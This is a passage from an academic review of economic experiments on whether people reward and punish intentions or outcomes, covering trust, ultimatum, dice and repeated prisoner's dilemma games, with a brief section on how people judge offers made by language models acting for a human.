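James Cox applied the same logic to gratitude, without using a random device. He started with the investment game, in which both players have $10. The first player sends any part of this to the second, the experimenter triples that amount, and the second player returns as much as she likes. Researchers had treated the returned money as evidence of reciprocity. In *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* (2000), Cox objected that the second player might have given the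 money away even if it had been hers from the start.

Cox therefore added a control game in which the first player makes no decision. Each pair starts with the amounts that a pair in the investment game held after the first player's transfer. Participants see how the two amounts are related but do not learn that other people's decisions produced them. Anything a second player gives in this game reflects altruism or a dislike of inequality, so only the extra amount that second players return in the investment game counts as reciprocity. In another control game, used to measure trust, the first player can send money but the second player cannot return any.

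EconPort's handbook entry on the version of the study that Cox published in 2004, *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, reports that 13 of 32 second players gave money in the control game. Cox found that second players returned more in the investment game, which is evidence of reciprocity. But Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, describe the share of returned money due to reciprocity as relatively small, and Falk and colleagues list the study among those with little or no evidence that intentions matter for rewards.

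Attempts to repeat the finding online have failed. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk*, recruited as many pairs as Cox but gave players $1 instead of $10. Second players returned an average of 63 cents in the investment game and gave an average of 54 cents in the control game, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Of the 27 in each game who had received money, 21 returned some of it in the investment game and 23 gave some in the control game. About half of the workers dropped out, which makes the samples harder to compare with Cox's. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, ran the three games with Americans recruited through the website Prolific and also found no significant difference in what second players returned. Both replications did reproduce Cox's result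 for trust.

It is therefore doubtful that people return much more money because somebody chose to send it, at least in the investment game. In the moonlighting game, however, players rewarded gifts far more when a person chose them than when dice did. Falk and colleagues suggest that kindness stands out more when the first player could have taken money instead. That would reconcile the results, but the experiments also differ in their stakes, participants and methods of collecting responses, so comparing them cannot confirm this explanation.

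### Unfair draws and machines that bargain

Even when a random device replaces the first player's decision, the responder may object to how the draw works as well as to the payoffs. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, distinguish the fairness of a procedure from the fairness of the allocation it produces. Their working paper, *Fair procedures. Evidence from games involving lotteries* (2006), reports that people accepted a lopsided outcome more readily from an unbiased draw than from a biased one. In a game where the players preferred different outcomes, proposing a fair lottery also led to much the same pattern of acceptance and rejection as proposing a fair split.

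A responder may therefore refuse a randomly drawn 8/2 split because the odds were unfair, even if they don't blame the proposer and would have accepted the same split from a fairer draw. Falk and colleagues set the odds of their dice to match human choices, which makes the two conditions comparable but doesn't make the draw neutral. Their dice gave B a 60% chance of a gift and a 27% chance of a loss. If those odds had been reversed, B might have punished A more, even though A would have been no more responsible for the outcome.

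The responder may also consider whether a person chose the move. A third party, such as the experimenter, has no stake in the outcome but still chooses it, and so can seem mean or careless. In Charness's experiment, employees took a loss to help their employer in 1 of 15 cases when the experimenter had set a wage of 20, and in 5 of 22 when a bingo cage had set it. Charness suspects that people feel less charitable when they can hold someone responsible, but counts this small could differ this much by chance. Across all wages, effort rose with the wage at nearly the same rate in both conditions.

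A computer can stand in for a die or act as somebody's negotiator. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) contrasts a 2003 experiment by Alan Sanfey and colleagues with two experiments from 2025. In the 2003 experiment, people reacted worse to low offers from humans than from computers. In the 2025 experiments, people rejected low offers from an AI system more often than the same offers from a person, or demanded higher offers when a language model was the proposer. Researchers who assume that no computer proposer has intentions would read the 2003 result as evidence that intentions matter, but that assumption doesn't readily explain the later results.

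Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,505 Americans how socially appropriate it would be to reject each possible division of 10 units in an ultimatum game. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, so the ratings measured what they believed the shared norm to be. In one condition a human made the offer to another human, and in another a language model made it on a human's behalf. Overall, participants considered it more appropriate to reject a model's offer than a human's. The difference was reliable only for offers of 6 to 10, which gave the responder more than half, and there it ranged from 0.12 to 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1.

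Anger at the model's greed does not easily explain why people would reject offers that leave little or nothing for the person it represents. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people thought the model was being unfair to that person. But rejecting the offer leaves that person with nothing, so it does not protect them. The participants were also judging what is appropriate, and did not have to give up 8 units to reject an offer of 8.

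In a companion experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated divisions that the recipient could not refuse, and considered it less appropriate for a language model than for a human to keep more than half. The Americans, however, did not consider it more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than one from a human. Niszczota and Antoniou take this to mean that people dislike stinginess in a machine but do not want to punish the person who chose to delegate the decision to it. The players in the dice experiment, by contrast, had no say in how the experimenter picked their moves. An experimenter who uses a computer in place of a die therefore has to tell the responder how the computer selects its move and that the first player had no say in using it.

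## Responses to moves chosen from a restricted set of options

When a die or a computer chooses the first player's move, the responder may object to the odds or to whoever set up the device. Experimenters can avoid this by leaving the decision with the first player and changing only which other moves were available. The responder then faces the same move, made by a person, with the same payoffs. If her response changes with the alternatives, the payoffs alone can't explain why.

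The options a player rejects matter because a choice shows what the player wants only by comparison with the alternatives. A proposer who offers 8/2 keeps 8 points and gives the responder 2. If he could have offered 5/5, he has taken 3 more points at her expense. If the alternative was 10/0, he has given up 2 points so that she can have them. If it was 2/8, he has only declined to give up 6 points for her.

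A last-move imitator ignores the partner's other options because it responds only to the move the partner made. In a prisoner's dilemma, it answers defection with defection whether the partner chose to defect or had no option to cooperate. In the ultimatum game, a responder can't copy the proposer's move, because the proposer makes an offer and the responder can only accept or refuse it. The nearest equivalent is a fixed rule such as "refuse any offer of 2 or less", which also gives the same answer to an offer whatever else the proposer could have offered. An outcome-based responder also ignores the alternatives.

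A changed answer therefore rules out these simple rules, but it doesn't establish that the responder was thinking about intentions. Two points may look better next to zero than next to five, even if nobody chose between them. An experimenter can check for this contrast effect by showing the responder the same list of options and having a die pick from it. In the moonlighting game, responses still shrank when dice picked from the same list, so contrast doesn't fully explain them. Most of the experiments below lack this check.

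### One offer with four different alternatives

*On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which used four miniature ultimatum games. In three of them, the proposer chose between an 8/2 offer and one alternative, which was 5/5, 2/8 or 10/0. In the fourth, the alternative was also 8/2, so the proposer had no real choice. The 45 responders played all four games and decided whether to accept each possible offer before they knew which one the proposer had made.

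The table compares their refusals with those in the most similar games that Hinz and Nicklisch later ran online. The last column shows how many of Hinz and Nicklisch's proposers chose 8/2 when they had an alternative.

| Alternative to 8/2 | Refusals in Falk and colleagues | Closest alternative in Hinz and Nicklisch | Refusals there | Proposers choosing 8/2 there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44.4% | 5/5 | 57% | 25% |
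| 2/8 | 26.7% | 3/7 | 48% | 61% |
| none | 18% | none | 36% | – |
| 10/0 | 8.9% | 9/1 | 32% | 86% |

With 45 responders, the first set of percentages corresponds to 20, 12, 8 and 4 people. Since the same people played every game, at least 16 of them must have refused 8/2 when the alternative was 5/5 but accepted it when the alternative was 10/0, which someone who cares only about payoffs would never do.

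The theories perform much as they did in Hinz and Nicklisch's two-option games. Inequality aversion fails because refusals varied with the alternative, and the midpoint formula wrongly predicts the most refusals when the alternative was 2/8. Falk and Fischbacher's theory correctly predicts the most refusals when the alternative was 5/5, but it predicts equal refusals in the other three games, where they fell from 12 to 8 to 4. Differences of four people in 45 are too small to support a conclusion on their own, but Hinz and Nicklisch found the same order among 427 responders.

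The 8 people who refused the split when the proposer had no alternative most likely disliked being 6 points behind, though some may have been objecting to an experimenter who offered them nothing better. At least 4 of the 8 accepted the same split when the proposer could have chosen 10/0 instead. Apparently, giving the proposer some credit for avoiding a worse offer was enough to outweigh their dislike of the gap.

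In the 2003 experiment, a majority of responders accepted 2 points both when the proposer could have offered an equal split and when the proposer could have kept everything. The alternative changed the response of roughly a third of responders, which is a large effect. Accounts of this result tend to simplify it. Collins, in *Reciprocity*, describes a proposer who can choose between $8/$2 and one other split, and reports that responders tend to reject $2 if the other split was $5/$5 and to accept it if the proposer could have kept everything.

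Refusals were 13 to 23 percentage points more common in Hinz and Nicklisch's study. Their participants had only a small chance of being paid for any decision, so refusing cost them little on average. Their alternatives also differed slightly, and a proposer who passes over 9/1 has been less generous than one who passes over 10/0. Other differences between a 1990s laboratory and a 2013 online survey could also have contributed. The ranking of the games by refusal rate is therefore more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

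How often proposers chose 8/2, shown in the last column of the table, may also explain that order. Proposers rarely chose 8/2 over 5/5 and nearly always chose it over 9/1, and responders refused it less often where it was more common. The pattern holds fairly well in the other two-option games: 16% of proposers chose 8/2 over 7/3 and 55% of responders refused it, while 52% chose it over 3/4 and 49% refused it. Responders may thus have been punishing a departure from what most people would do, instead of weighing what the proposer had given up. However, they never saw these percentages, so they would have had to guess them. The pattern also does not hold in one of the four-option games, where only 9% of proposers chose 8/2 but only 48% of responders refused it.

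Responders' judgments of the proposer's character could also produce the main result. In *Experimental Evidence and New Theories* (2006), Fehr and Schmidt describe a theory by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer in which the value a player places on another's payoff depends on what sort of person the other player is. With only two types of people, the theory roughly reproduces the main pattern, in which a responder refuses 80/20 if the proposer could have offered 50/50 and accepts it if the proposer had no choice. Fehr and Schmidt consider the theory flexible but hard to apply to more complicated games. The mini-ultimatum results are strong evidence against theories based only on payoffs, but much weaker evidence for any one account of what else responders consider.

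Brandts and Solà (2001), in *Reference Points and Negative Reciprocity in Simple Sequential Games*, also studied how punishment depends on what else the first player could have done, and Falk and Fischbacher cite it among the evidence that fair intentions matter. Nicklisch and Wolff (2012) cite Falk and colleagues' four games and a 2005 paper by James Cox and Cary Deck, *On the Nature of Reciprocal Motives*, as showing that both intentions and payoffs matter.

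EconPort's teaching module *Mini-Ultimatum Game Experiment* adds two control games to a mini-ultimatum game, much as Cox did with the investment game. One separates a proposer's generosity from fear of rejection, and the other separates a responder's wish to punish from dislike of inequality.

### Voluntary and involuntary trust

Gratitude can also depend on what else the partner could have done. Rabin's theory predicts that a player will defect against a partner who had no option but to cooperate. Fehr and Schmidt point out that a sufficiently inequality-averse player would cooperate in return no matter why the partner cooperated.

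In *Positive Reciprocity and Intentions in Trust Games*, McCabe, Rigdon and Smith (2003) tested these predictions with a small trust game. In the voluntary version, the first player could end the game with 20 for each player or pass the decision to the second. The second player then chose between 25 for each and a split that gave her 30 and the first player 15. In the involuntary version, the first player had no decision, and the game began with the second player's choice.

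The second player had the same options in both versions. Choosing the even split cost her 5 and gave the first player 10. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, she should choose it if β, which measures how much she dislikes being ahead, is above 1/3, regardless of how she came to have the choice. But in the voluntary version alone, the first player had given up a certain 20 and risked ending up with 15.

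About 65% of second players chose the even split after voluntary trust, and about 33% did so when the first player had no choice. Roughly half of the cooperation that followed voluntary trust would therefore have occurred without any trust to reward. The difference between the two rates contradicts theories based only on payoffs. Rabin's theory does not easily explain the 33%, because those players gave up money for someone who had shown them no kindness.

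Removing the first player's 20/20 option in the involuntary version meant that the first player no longer chose to trust, and that the second player could no longer see what both would have earned without that trust. Without this comparison, 25 for each may have looked less like a shared gain. An involuntary version that displayed the 20/20 outcome but used a die roll to rule it out would separate the effect of choice from the effect of the comparison.

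Results from changing the options more gradually give less support to theories of intention. Hinz and Nicklisch describe a 2011 experiment by Vittorio Pelligra that varied what would happen if the first player did not trust the second. This outside option determined whether trusting was kind or unkind to the second player by Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's measure. Second players were equally trustworthy in each condition. People may distinguish someone who chose to trust them from someone who had no choice, but not work out how generous the choice was.

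Hinz and Nicklisch also cite a 2010 study by Geert Dhaene and Jan Bouckaert in support of the same theory. Dhaene and Bouckaert asked players in a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a mini-ultimatum game what they expected of each other. The second players' moves largely agreed with what the theory predicts from their stated beliefs. Pelligra's result could therefore mean that his players held different beliefs from those he assumed, or that other motives dominated in his game.

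### Differences between responders

Hinz and Nicklisch asked each responder about every game, so we can count how many changed their answer. An average refusal rate can't show whether everyone gives intentions some weight or a few people give them a lot. When the alternative was 5/5, 245 people refused 8/2, and when it was 3/7, 204 did. In all, 186 people refused in both games, 59 refused only when the alternative was 5/5, and 18 refused only when it was 3/7. Most people gave the same answer both times, and the intention mattered to a minority.

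Some of this switching was probably carelessness. In the game with no alternative, responders had to answer the same 8/2 offer twice, and 16 of the 427 accepted it once and refused it once. The refusal rate differed by four percentage points between that game and the one with 9/1 as the alternative, but 45 people became more lenient and 30 became harsher. No theory discussed so far explains why someone would refuse 8/2 only when the proposer had passed over a worse offer.

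Nicklisch and Wolff (2011), in *On the Nature of Reciprocity*, studied how people punish as well as whether they do. An ordinary refusal leaves both players with nothing, so it doesn't show how harshly the responder wanted to punish the proposer. In their experiment, a proposer divided 12 euros, and a responder who refused kept a fixed fraction of the offer and chose the proposer's payoff. The fraction was a half for 76 responders and a quarter for the other 77. Each responder answered all 13 possible offers one at a time, in random order and without being able to look back, so that a wish to seem consistent would not produce a smooth pattern.

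Suppose the proposer offers 4 and the fraction is a half. If the responder accepts, she gets 4 and the proposer gets 8. If she refuses, she gets 2 and can give the proposer anything from 0 to 10 at no further cost. A responder who only wants more money accepts. An inequality-averse responder who refuses sets the proposer's payoff to 2, equal to her own. In most reciprocity theories, including Rabin's and Falk and Fischbacher's, a responder who refuses sets it to 0, because any unkindness makes her want to lower his payoff and lowering it further costs her nothing.

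Fewer than 10% of the responders fitted the selfish pattern, 16 to 17% equalized payoffs, and 18 to 38% punished as hard as they could. Others, whom Nicklisch and Wolff call gradual reciprocators, left the proposer with more when the offer had been better, though usually not with an equal share. Cox, Friedman and Sadiraj's 2008 model can accommodate another 27 to 47% of the observations, although Nicklisch and Wolff point out that it does not predict them. Gradual reciprocators apparently judge how unkind an offer was and match their punishment to it, which the standard theories do not allow for when punishment is free.

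The shares also depended on the cost of refusing. When refusal cost three quarters of the offer instead of half, about 20% of the population seemed to move from gradual to maximum punishment. The proposer could make the same offers in both conditions, so his options can't explain the shift. Nicklisch and Wolff suggest that people retaliate more harshly when their second-best outcome is much worse than their best, but they left that idea for later research. The finding complicates comparisons of refusal rates across games, because the same person can look like a different type when only the cost of punishing has changed.

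### Experiments in which motives hardly mattered

Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (1998) found no significant effect of the first player's options on responses, as Strassmair (2009) reports in *Can intentions spoil the kindness of a gift?* *Measuring Motivations for the Reciprocal Responses Observed in a Simple Dilemma Game* compared responses to a move when it was the first player's most generous option and when it was the least generous, the same kind of contrast as between 10/0 and 5/5 in the mini-ultimatum games.

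Strassmair's experiment kept the first player's options the same but varied the likely motive for giving. Player A had 20 points and could send B any multiple of 5, which the experimenter tripled. A lottery then decided whether B could return anything, with an 80% chance in one condition and a 50% chance in the other. Everyone knew the chance beforehand. A gift may be an investment when repayment is likely, so the same gift looks more generous when repayment is less likely. Strassmair's versions of the reciprocity theories therefore predict that B will return at least as much in the 50% condition, and often more.

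The amounts returned did not differ between the conditions. B players returned more when A transferred more, but they did not respond to which motive for the transfer was more likely. In case B players had misjudged how much A expected back, Strassmair asked them what they thought A expected, and found no sign that those who thought A expected more returned less.

A questionnaire after the game gave some evidence that B players felt more appreciation in the 50% condition and more anger and contempt in the 80% condition. In an earlier version of Strassmair's paper, these differences are significant for some of the intermediate transfers. B players may have noticed the difference in motive and even minded it, but they paid A the same amount in both conditions.

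This null result deserves limited weight. B players made a decision only if their lottery let the game continue. With 20 pairs in one condition and 30 in the other, the odds imply that about 16 and 15 B players decided, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The manipulation was also mild, because a selfish A could hope for a reward in either condition. Luca Stanca and colleagues used a stronger manipulation. According to Strassmair, some of their first players did not know when they sent money that the recipient could send any back, so they can't have been hoping for repayment. Second players' returns rose more steeply with the amount sent in that condition than in an ordinary trust game.

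The difference between punishing and rewarding might explain some of the disagreement. The mini-ultimatum games measure refusals, while Pelligra and Strassmair measured money returned, and people may examine motives more closely when someone has treated them badly. McCabe and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because a rewarding response roughly doubled when trust was voluntary. Weak manipulations don't fully explain the null results either. Strassmair's manipulation was weak, but Bolton and colleagues changed a move from the most generous option to the least generous.

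How the experimenters presented the games could matter as well. Responders in the four mini-ultimatum games saw the same 8/2 offer each time with only the alternative changing, which draws their attention to the alternative and may lead them to think it should matter. Strassmair's participants saw only one version. These explanations remain largely untested, because the experiments differ in several respects at once. Researchers could give each of the four mini-ultimatum games to a separate group of responders and compare their refusal rates with those of people who play all four. This would at least show how much of the effect depends on seeing the alternative change.

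## Single-encounter games in which accidents reverse the intended move

Experiments can remove the intention behind a move or change its meaning by having dice or a computer choose the move, or by restricting the partner's options. In a crossed design, the partner chooses a move, chance can then reverse it, and the responder sees both the choice and the result.

Reversing the intended move is a stronger test than removing the intention. When a die roll determines the whole move, a responder who punishes less is reacting to the lack of a choice, which doesn't show how much a good intention would count against a bad outcome. An accidental defection by a partner who meant to cooperate tests this, but a responder who is simply lenient would forgive it too. The experimenter therefore also needs the opposite case, in which the partner means harm and fails. Leniency alone can't explain why a responder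 would forgive the accident but punish the failed attempt.

### A wage and a coin flip

Charness and Levine give a further reason for crossing the two in *The Road to Hell* (2004), the working-paper version of their 2007 article. People may be more generous towards someone who had no choice, so comparing a person with a random device may measure more than intention. In their experiment, every outcome depended on both the partner's choice and chance.

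In the experiment, 122 students played firms and another 122 played workers. Each firm had $12 and paid its worker either $4 or $8. The experimenter then flipped a coin in front of the worker, which added $2 to her pay or took $2 away. A high wage with bad luck and a low wage with good luck therefore both left her with $6. The worker knew the wage and the result of the flip, and she could do nothing, spend $1 to give the firm $4, or spend $1 to take $4 from it. Each worker faced two different firms. The table combines both versions of the experiment.

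| Wage and luck | Worker's pay | Responses | Punished | Rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wage, bad luck | $2 | 81 | 28 (35%) | 4 (5%) |
| Low wage, good luck | $6 | 71 | 22 (31%) | 4 (6%) |
| High wage, bad luck | $6 | 53 | 3 (6%) | 15 (28%) |
| High wage, good luck | $10 | 39 | 1 (3%) | 23 (59%) |

In the first version, the coin affected only the worker, so the firm still had $8 after a low wage and $4 after a high one. Workers with $6 might have treated the two kinds of firm differently because one was richer. The second version removed this difference. The firm started with $14, and whatever the coin gave the worker came out of the firm's money.

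After a low wage and bad luck, the firm had $12 and the worker $2. Either good luck or a high wage would have changed this to $8 and $6, so a worker who responded only to outcomes would have reacted to both changes in the same way. But good luck lowered the share of workers who punished only from 42% to 40%, while a high wage lowered it to 9%.

Rewards also depended on luck. Hardly any workers rewarded a low wage, whatever their luck, but they rewarded a high wage about twice as often after good luck as after bad. Most of that gap comes from the second version, in which 11 of 19 lucky workers and 3 of 22 unlucky ones rewarded the firm. In that version, a worker's bad luck had already benefited the firm, and rewarding the firm would have put the worker further behind. In the first version, 60% of lucky workers and 39% of unlucky ones rewarded a high wage, and the effect of luck was not statistically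 significant.

### Dice with different odds

In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) found nearly the opposite. Player 1 divided $10 with Player 2 by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. The selfish die gave Player 1 everything on a roll of 1 to 4, split the money evenly on a 5 and gave Player 2 everything on a 6. The fair die usually produced an even split and the generous die usually gave Player 2 everything, but any die could produce any of the three results.

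Player 2 stated in advance how much to add to or subtract from Player 1's money, up to $9 either way, for each of the nine combinations of die and result. Responding cost Player 2 nothing. The experimenters carried out the response in only one game in ten, so Player 1 had little reason to choose a fairer die to avoid a deduction.

Of the 30 people who played as Player 2, 14 (46.7%) responded to both Player 1's choice of die and the result, 11 (36.7%) responded only to the result, and none responded only to the choice of die. The other five added $9 in every case. On average, a selfish result lowered the response by $4.29 compared with an even split, while choosing the selfish die lowered it by $1.47 compared with the fair die. Choosing the generous die did not reliably increase Player 1's reward.

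Confusion about the odds doesn't explain this. When asked to guess which die Player 1 would roll, 28 of the 30 justified their guess by citing the die's most likely result. Even the 14 who took the choice of die into account responded more than twice as strongly to a selfish result as to a selfish choice.

Two other groups played without accidents. In one, Player 1 had to roll a single die that made all three results equally likely, and a selfish result lowered the response by $2.17. A dislike of unequal payoffs can therefore account for about half of the $4.29. Cushman and colleagues attribute the rest to control. They argue that people hold someone responsible for a bad result if that person had some influence over it, even when the person was trying to avoid it. In the other group, Player 1 chose the split directly, and a selfish choice lowered the response by $5.77.

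The control effect may explain some of the drop in punishment in the earlier comparisons between people and random devices, because a die that replaces the first player's choice removes control along with intention.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments varied intentions by different amounts. In the wage experiment, the wage and the coin each changed the worker's pay by $4. In the dice experiment, an even split gave Player 2 $5 more than a selfish result, but choosing the fair die over the selfish one raised Player 2's average share by only $2.50, assuming that both dice gave their usual result equally often. Per dollar of difference to Player 2, responders took off 86 cents for the result and 59 cents for the choice, a much narrower gap than in the raw figures. But the difference in amounts can't be the whole explanation, because luck hardly affected punishment in the wage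 experiment.

A wage also shows intention more clearly than a choice of die. The worker sees how much money the firm gave up for her, whereas Player 2 sees only which odds Player 1 preferred. Most people understood what the choice of die meant, but they may still have found it weaker evidence of intention than a payment.

Responders may also have blamed Player 1 for the roll. Player 1 picked the die and threw it, while the experimenter would have flipped the coin whatever the firm paid. Charness and Levine expected people to be less forgiving when a good intention fails through lack of effort or skill. But blame for taking a risk makes little sense when every option is risky, as in the simpler game in *To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015). The player had $4 and a choice of two dice, and even the fair die had a one-in-three chance of leaving the responder with nothing. The result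 still affected punishments and rewards as much as the choice of die did.

The results of the two experiments conflict most on how people punish. In the wage experiment, luck affected rewards but hardly affected punishments. In the three-dice experiment, a selfish choice lowered the response but a generous one did not raise it, and the control effect appeared only after selfish results.

*Beyond Outcomes* (Schächtele, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2011) combined features of both. The first player chose among three wheels of fortune that divided 30 tokens. After seeing the wheel and the result, the responder could add or subtract tokens, paying one for every three. Choosing the stingy wheel instead of the fair one lowered the response by about 4 tokens, while a stingy result lowered it by about 1, which could have been chance. Only eight people made these decisions. The researchers suspected that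 asking for responses in advance, as Cushman and colleagues did, makes people respond less emotionally and so weakens the effect of intentions.

A larger experiment casts doubt on that explanation. *Reprocity and Uncertainty* (Gago, 2020) also collected responses in advance, from 93 people in Madrid, but responders lost one point for every three they added or subtracted. In one game, the first player could split 100 points evenly or choose a lottery that gave an 80/20 split five times in six and an even split otherwise. In another, the first player could take 80/20 for certain or choose a lottery that gave an even split five times in six and 80/20 otherwise. In a third, a die decided the split from the start. The table shows the average number of points responders assigned.

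| Result | Unkind lottery | Kind lottery | Die decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | −7.97 | −3.29 | −3.32 |
| 50/50 | −4.68 | – | −0.10 |

Responders took points away after an accidental 80/20 split, but no more than when a die had produced it. Without the third game for comparison, this would have looked like punishment for an accident. Responders also punished first players who chose the unkind lottery when it happened to produce an even split. Whichever split the lottery produced, they took about 4.6 more points from a first player who had chosen unkindly than they did when a die had decided.

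The cost of responding fits these results better than the timing of the response does.

| Experiment | Cost of responding | Asked in advance | Larger effect on punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Levine | $1 to take $4 | no | intention |
| Schächtele and colleagues | 1 token per 3 | no | intention |
| Gago | 1 point per 3 | yes | intention |
| Martin and Cushman | free | yes | about equal |
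| Cushman and colleagues | free | yes | outcome |

People may readily even out payoffs when it costs them nothing, but pay to punish only when someone meant them harm. Cushman and colleagues saw no obvious reason why a cost would affect one motive more than the other, and none of these experiments varied the cost alone. A wish for equal payoffs also doesn't explain the control effect in Cushman and colleagues' results, which Gago's results contradict. A 2012 experiment by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher is another exception. According to Gago, their responders did not punish a first player who had left the decision to someone else or to a random device if the result was good. Gago explains this by arguing that delegating was not clearly unkind in that experiment.

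### Reversed trust and shocks to effort

People usually have to judge an accident without seeing what the other person intended. Cox and Deck studied this with a trust game in *Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable* (2006). The first player could end the game with $10 each or trust the second player, who then either kept all $40 or kept $25 and gave the first player $15. The computer reversed the first player's choice one time in four. The second player knew the odds but not whether a reversal had occurred.

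In the game with reversals, 11 of 20 second players (55%) chose to share, compared with 21 of 33 (64%) in a game without reversals. When a coin made the first move or the first player had no move, 15 of 44 (34%) shared. Cox and Deck conclude that people give others the benefit of the doubt.

The results also fit a less charitable rule, in which second players simply weighed the two possibilities, intended trust and a reversal, by their odds. Of the 59 first players, 20 chose to trust, so about 61% of the decisions that reached a second player should have followed intended trust. If second players shared 64% of the time after intended trust and 34% of the time after a reversal, 52% would share overall, which is close to the observed rate. With only 20 decisions, the observed rate isn't clearly different from that of either comparison group.

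First players trusted 34% of the time when reversals were possible and 50% of the time when they weren't. Reversals alone give no reason to trust less, because they can undo either choice. A first player who cares only about her average earnings should trust in both games if she thinks the chance that the second player will share is above two thirds. Apparently, some first players expected second players to be less forgiving than they actually were.

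*Principal-Agent Settings with Random Shocks* (Rubin and Sheremeta, 2015) reports an experiment in which luck affected how hard a worker seemed to have worked. An employer offered a wage and requested a level of effort, and the worker then chose how much to provide. In two of the three conditions, the computer added a random number between −2 and 2 to the effort. The employer could then raise or cut the worker's pay by up to 50 points, at a cost to the employer of a tenth of the change. The 216 participants played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners.

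Average effort was 6.40 without random shocks and 4.69 with them, even when the employer could see both the effort and the shock. When workers had done less than requested, employers who could see both cut pay by an average of 11 points after a bad shock and 3 after a good one. Rubin and Sheremeta conclude that employers reciprocate outcomes at least in part. If a worker's bonus depends partly on luck, effort does less to secure it, so workers put in less effort.

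Davis, Kerschbamer and Oexl (2017), in *Is reciprocity really outcome-based?*, repeated the experiment in Innsbruck and found that shocks reduced effort only when employers couldn't see them. Their employers also gave some weight to visible luck, but far more to the worker's effort. Whatever the shock, workers who did exactly what the employer had requested received over 20 points more in adjustments than those who did less.

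Davis and colleagues then reanalysed the original data and found a similar pattern of rewards and punishments. The main exception was the first round with visible shocks. In that round, 33% of employers in the original experiment who received at least the effort they requested still punished the worker, compared with 7% in Innsbruck. This could have convinced workers early on that effort would not protect them from punishment. The lower effort in the original study is therefore weak evidence that employers cared mostly about outcomes.

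### Error or policy

People who punish accidents may be making a mistake. Being upset by a bad result may affect how they judge the person who caused it, or they may infer from the result that the person was careless. Charness and Levine cite a 1991 study in which doctors reviewed identical cases with randomly assigned outcomes and more often rated the care as substandard when the outcome was bad. Responders in these games have less reason to infer carelessness, because they can see the wage or the die.

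Cushman and colleagues suggest that punishing accidents teaches partners to avoid causing them. This would explain why people punish more when the partner has some control, since someone with no control over the result can't learn to do better.

Martin and Cushman tested this idea by giving a second group of responders a different decision. After seeing the die and the result, these responders could keep the same partner for another round or switch to a new one. Of the 31 people in this group, 24 took the partner's choice of die into account and 8 took the result into account. Among the 31 who could punish or reward, 14 took the choice into account and 14 took the result into account. If a bad result just distorted people's judgment, it should have affected both decisions. Leaving a partner doesn't teach them to avoid accidents, so a person deciding whether to stay does better to look at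 intentions. Martin and Cushman suggest that defecting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may be more like leaving than punishing, which would explain why people in such games respond mainly to intentions.

Some of the difference could also come from a dislike of inequality, because taking money from a partner who has more makes the payoffs more equal, while switching partners does not. This experiment had no condition without control to measure that effect.

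Teaching also had no use in the punishment game, because the players were anonymous and met once, and a partner who had rolled the fair die had already made the best choice available. Martin and Cushman reply that people bring habits from longer relationships into the laboratory, where they don't help. But in a pilot version where the same pair could meet again, and teaching could have been useful, responders almost never punished or rewarded, because they feared retaliation. Punishing accidents can also teach the wrong lesson, as it may have done when employers punished workers who had met their requests.

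Cushman and colleagues give another reason to judge by outcomes: people can lie about their intentions. In a second experiment by Schächtele and colleagues, responders saw only which wheel the first player claimed to have chosen, and first players claimed a kinder wheel than their real one in 90 of 128 rounds. Responders disbelieved most of the claims. If people rely on outcomes to guard against deception, outcomes should have mattered more here than when responders could see the wheel. Schächtele and colleagues found no such difference, but each experiment had only eight responders, so they could have missed a moderate one.

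## Repeated games in which players see what their partner intended

In a single encounter, a player who pays to punish or reward her partner gets nothing back. When the two play repeatedly, her response also affects what the partner does next. Punishing an accident may lose her a partner who meant to go on cooperating, and overlooking a failed attempt to defect may encourage another. A player who responds to her partner's intentions in repeated play may therefore be reciprocating them or protecting her own future earnings.

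### Cooperation with visible intentions

Rand and colleagues analysed repeated prisoner's dilemmas that 338 people played in a Harvard laboratory. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another with the same partner, so a game lasted about eight rounds on average. When a game ended, participants started a new one with someone else. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner either 3 or 8 points, depending on the session, so the ratio of benefit to cost was 1.5 or 4. Defecting changed neither player's score. Participants earned $1 for every 30 points and saw the moves labelled only as A and B.

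In one condition, the computer reversed moves at the 1-in-8 error rate, and players could see what their partner had intended. In another, it reversed moves just as often, but players couldn't see what their partner had intended. In the third, every move took effect as chosen. The table shows how often people cooperated in their last four games, when they had some experience.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Intentions shown | Intentions hidden | No errors |
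|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 32% | 49% |
| 4 | 75% | 59% | 78% |

People cooperated much less when they could not see intentions. When they could, and so could recognise errors, they cooperated about as often as people whose moves never went wrong. The 11-point gap between these two conditions at the low ratio could have arisen by chance. The comparison is not fully randomised, because three of the six groups, including both groups with hidden intentions, came from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.

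The computer also reported every intention truthfully, so players could trust what they saw. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) instead had players announce their own intended moves. Most announcements were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. Announcements increased cooperation when the returns from cooperating were high and reduced it when they were low.

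### Estimating players' strategies

A cooperation rate doesn't reveal what players were responding to, so Rand and colleagues estimated which strategies they used. They started with 38 candidates and narrowed these down to 17. Their method assumes that each person follows one strategy throughout the last four games but occasionally slips, with probability *q*. If *m* of a person's *n* moves contradict a strategy, the probability that someone using it would make exactly those moves is

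q^m · (1 − q)^(n − m)

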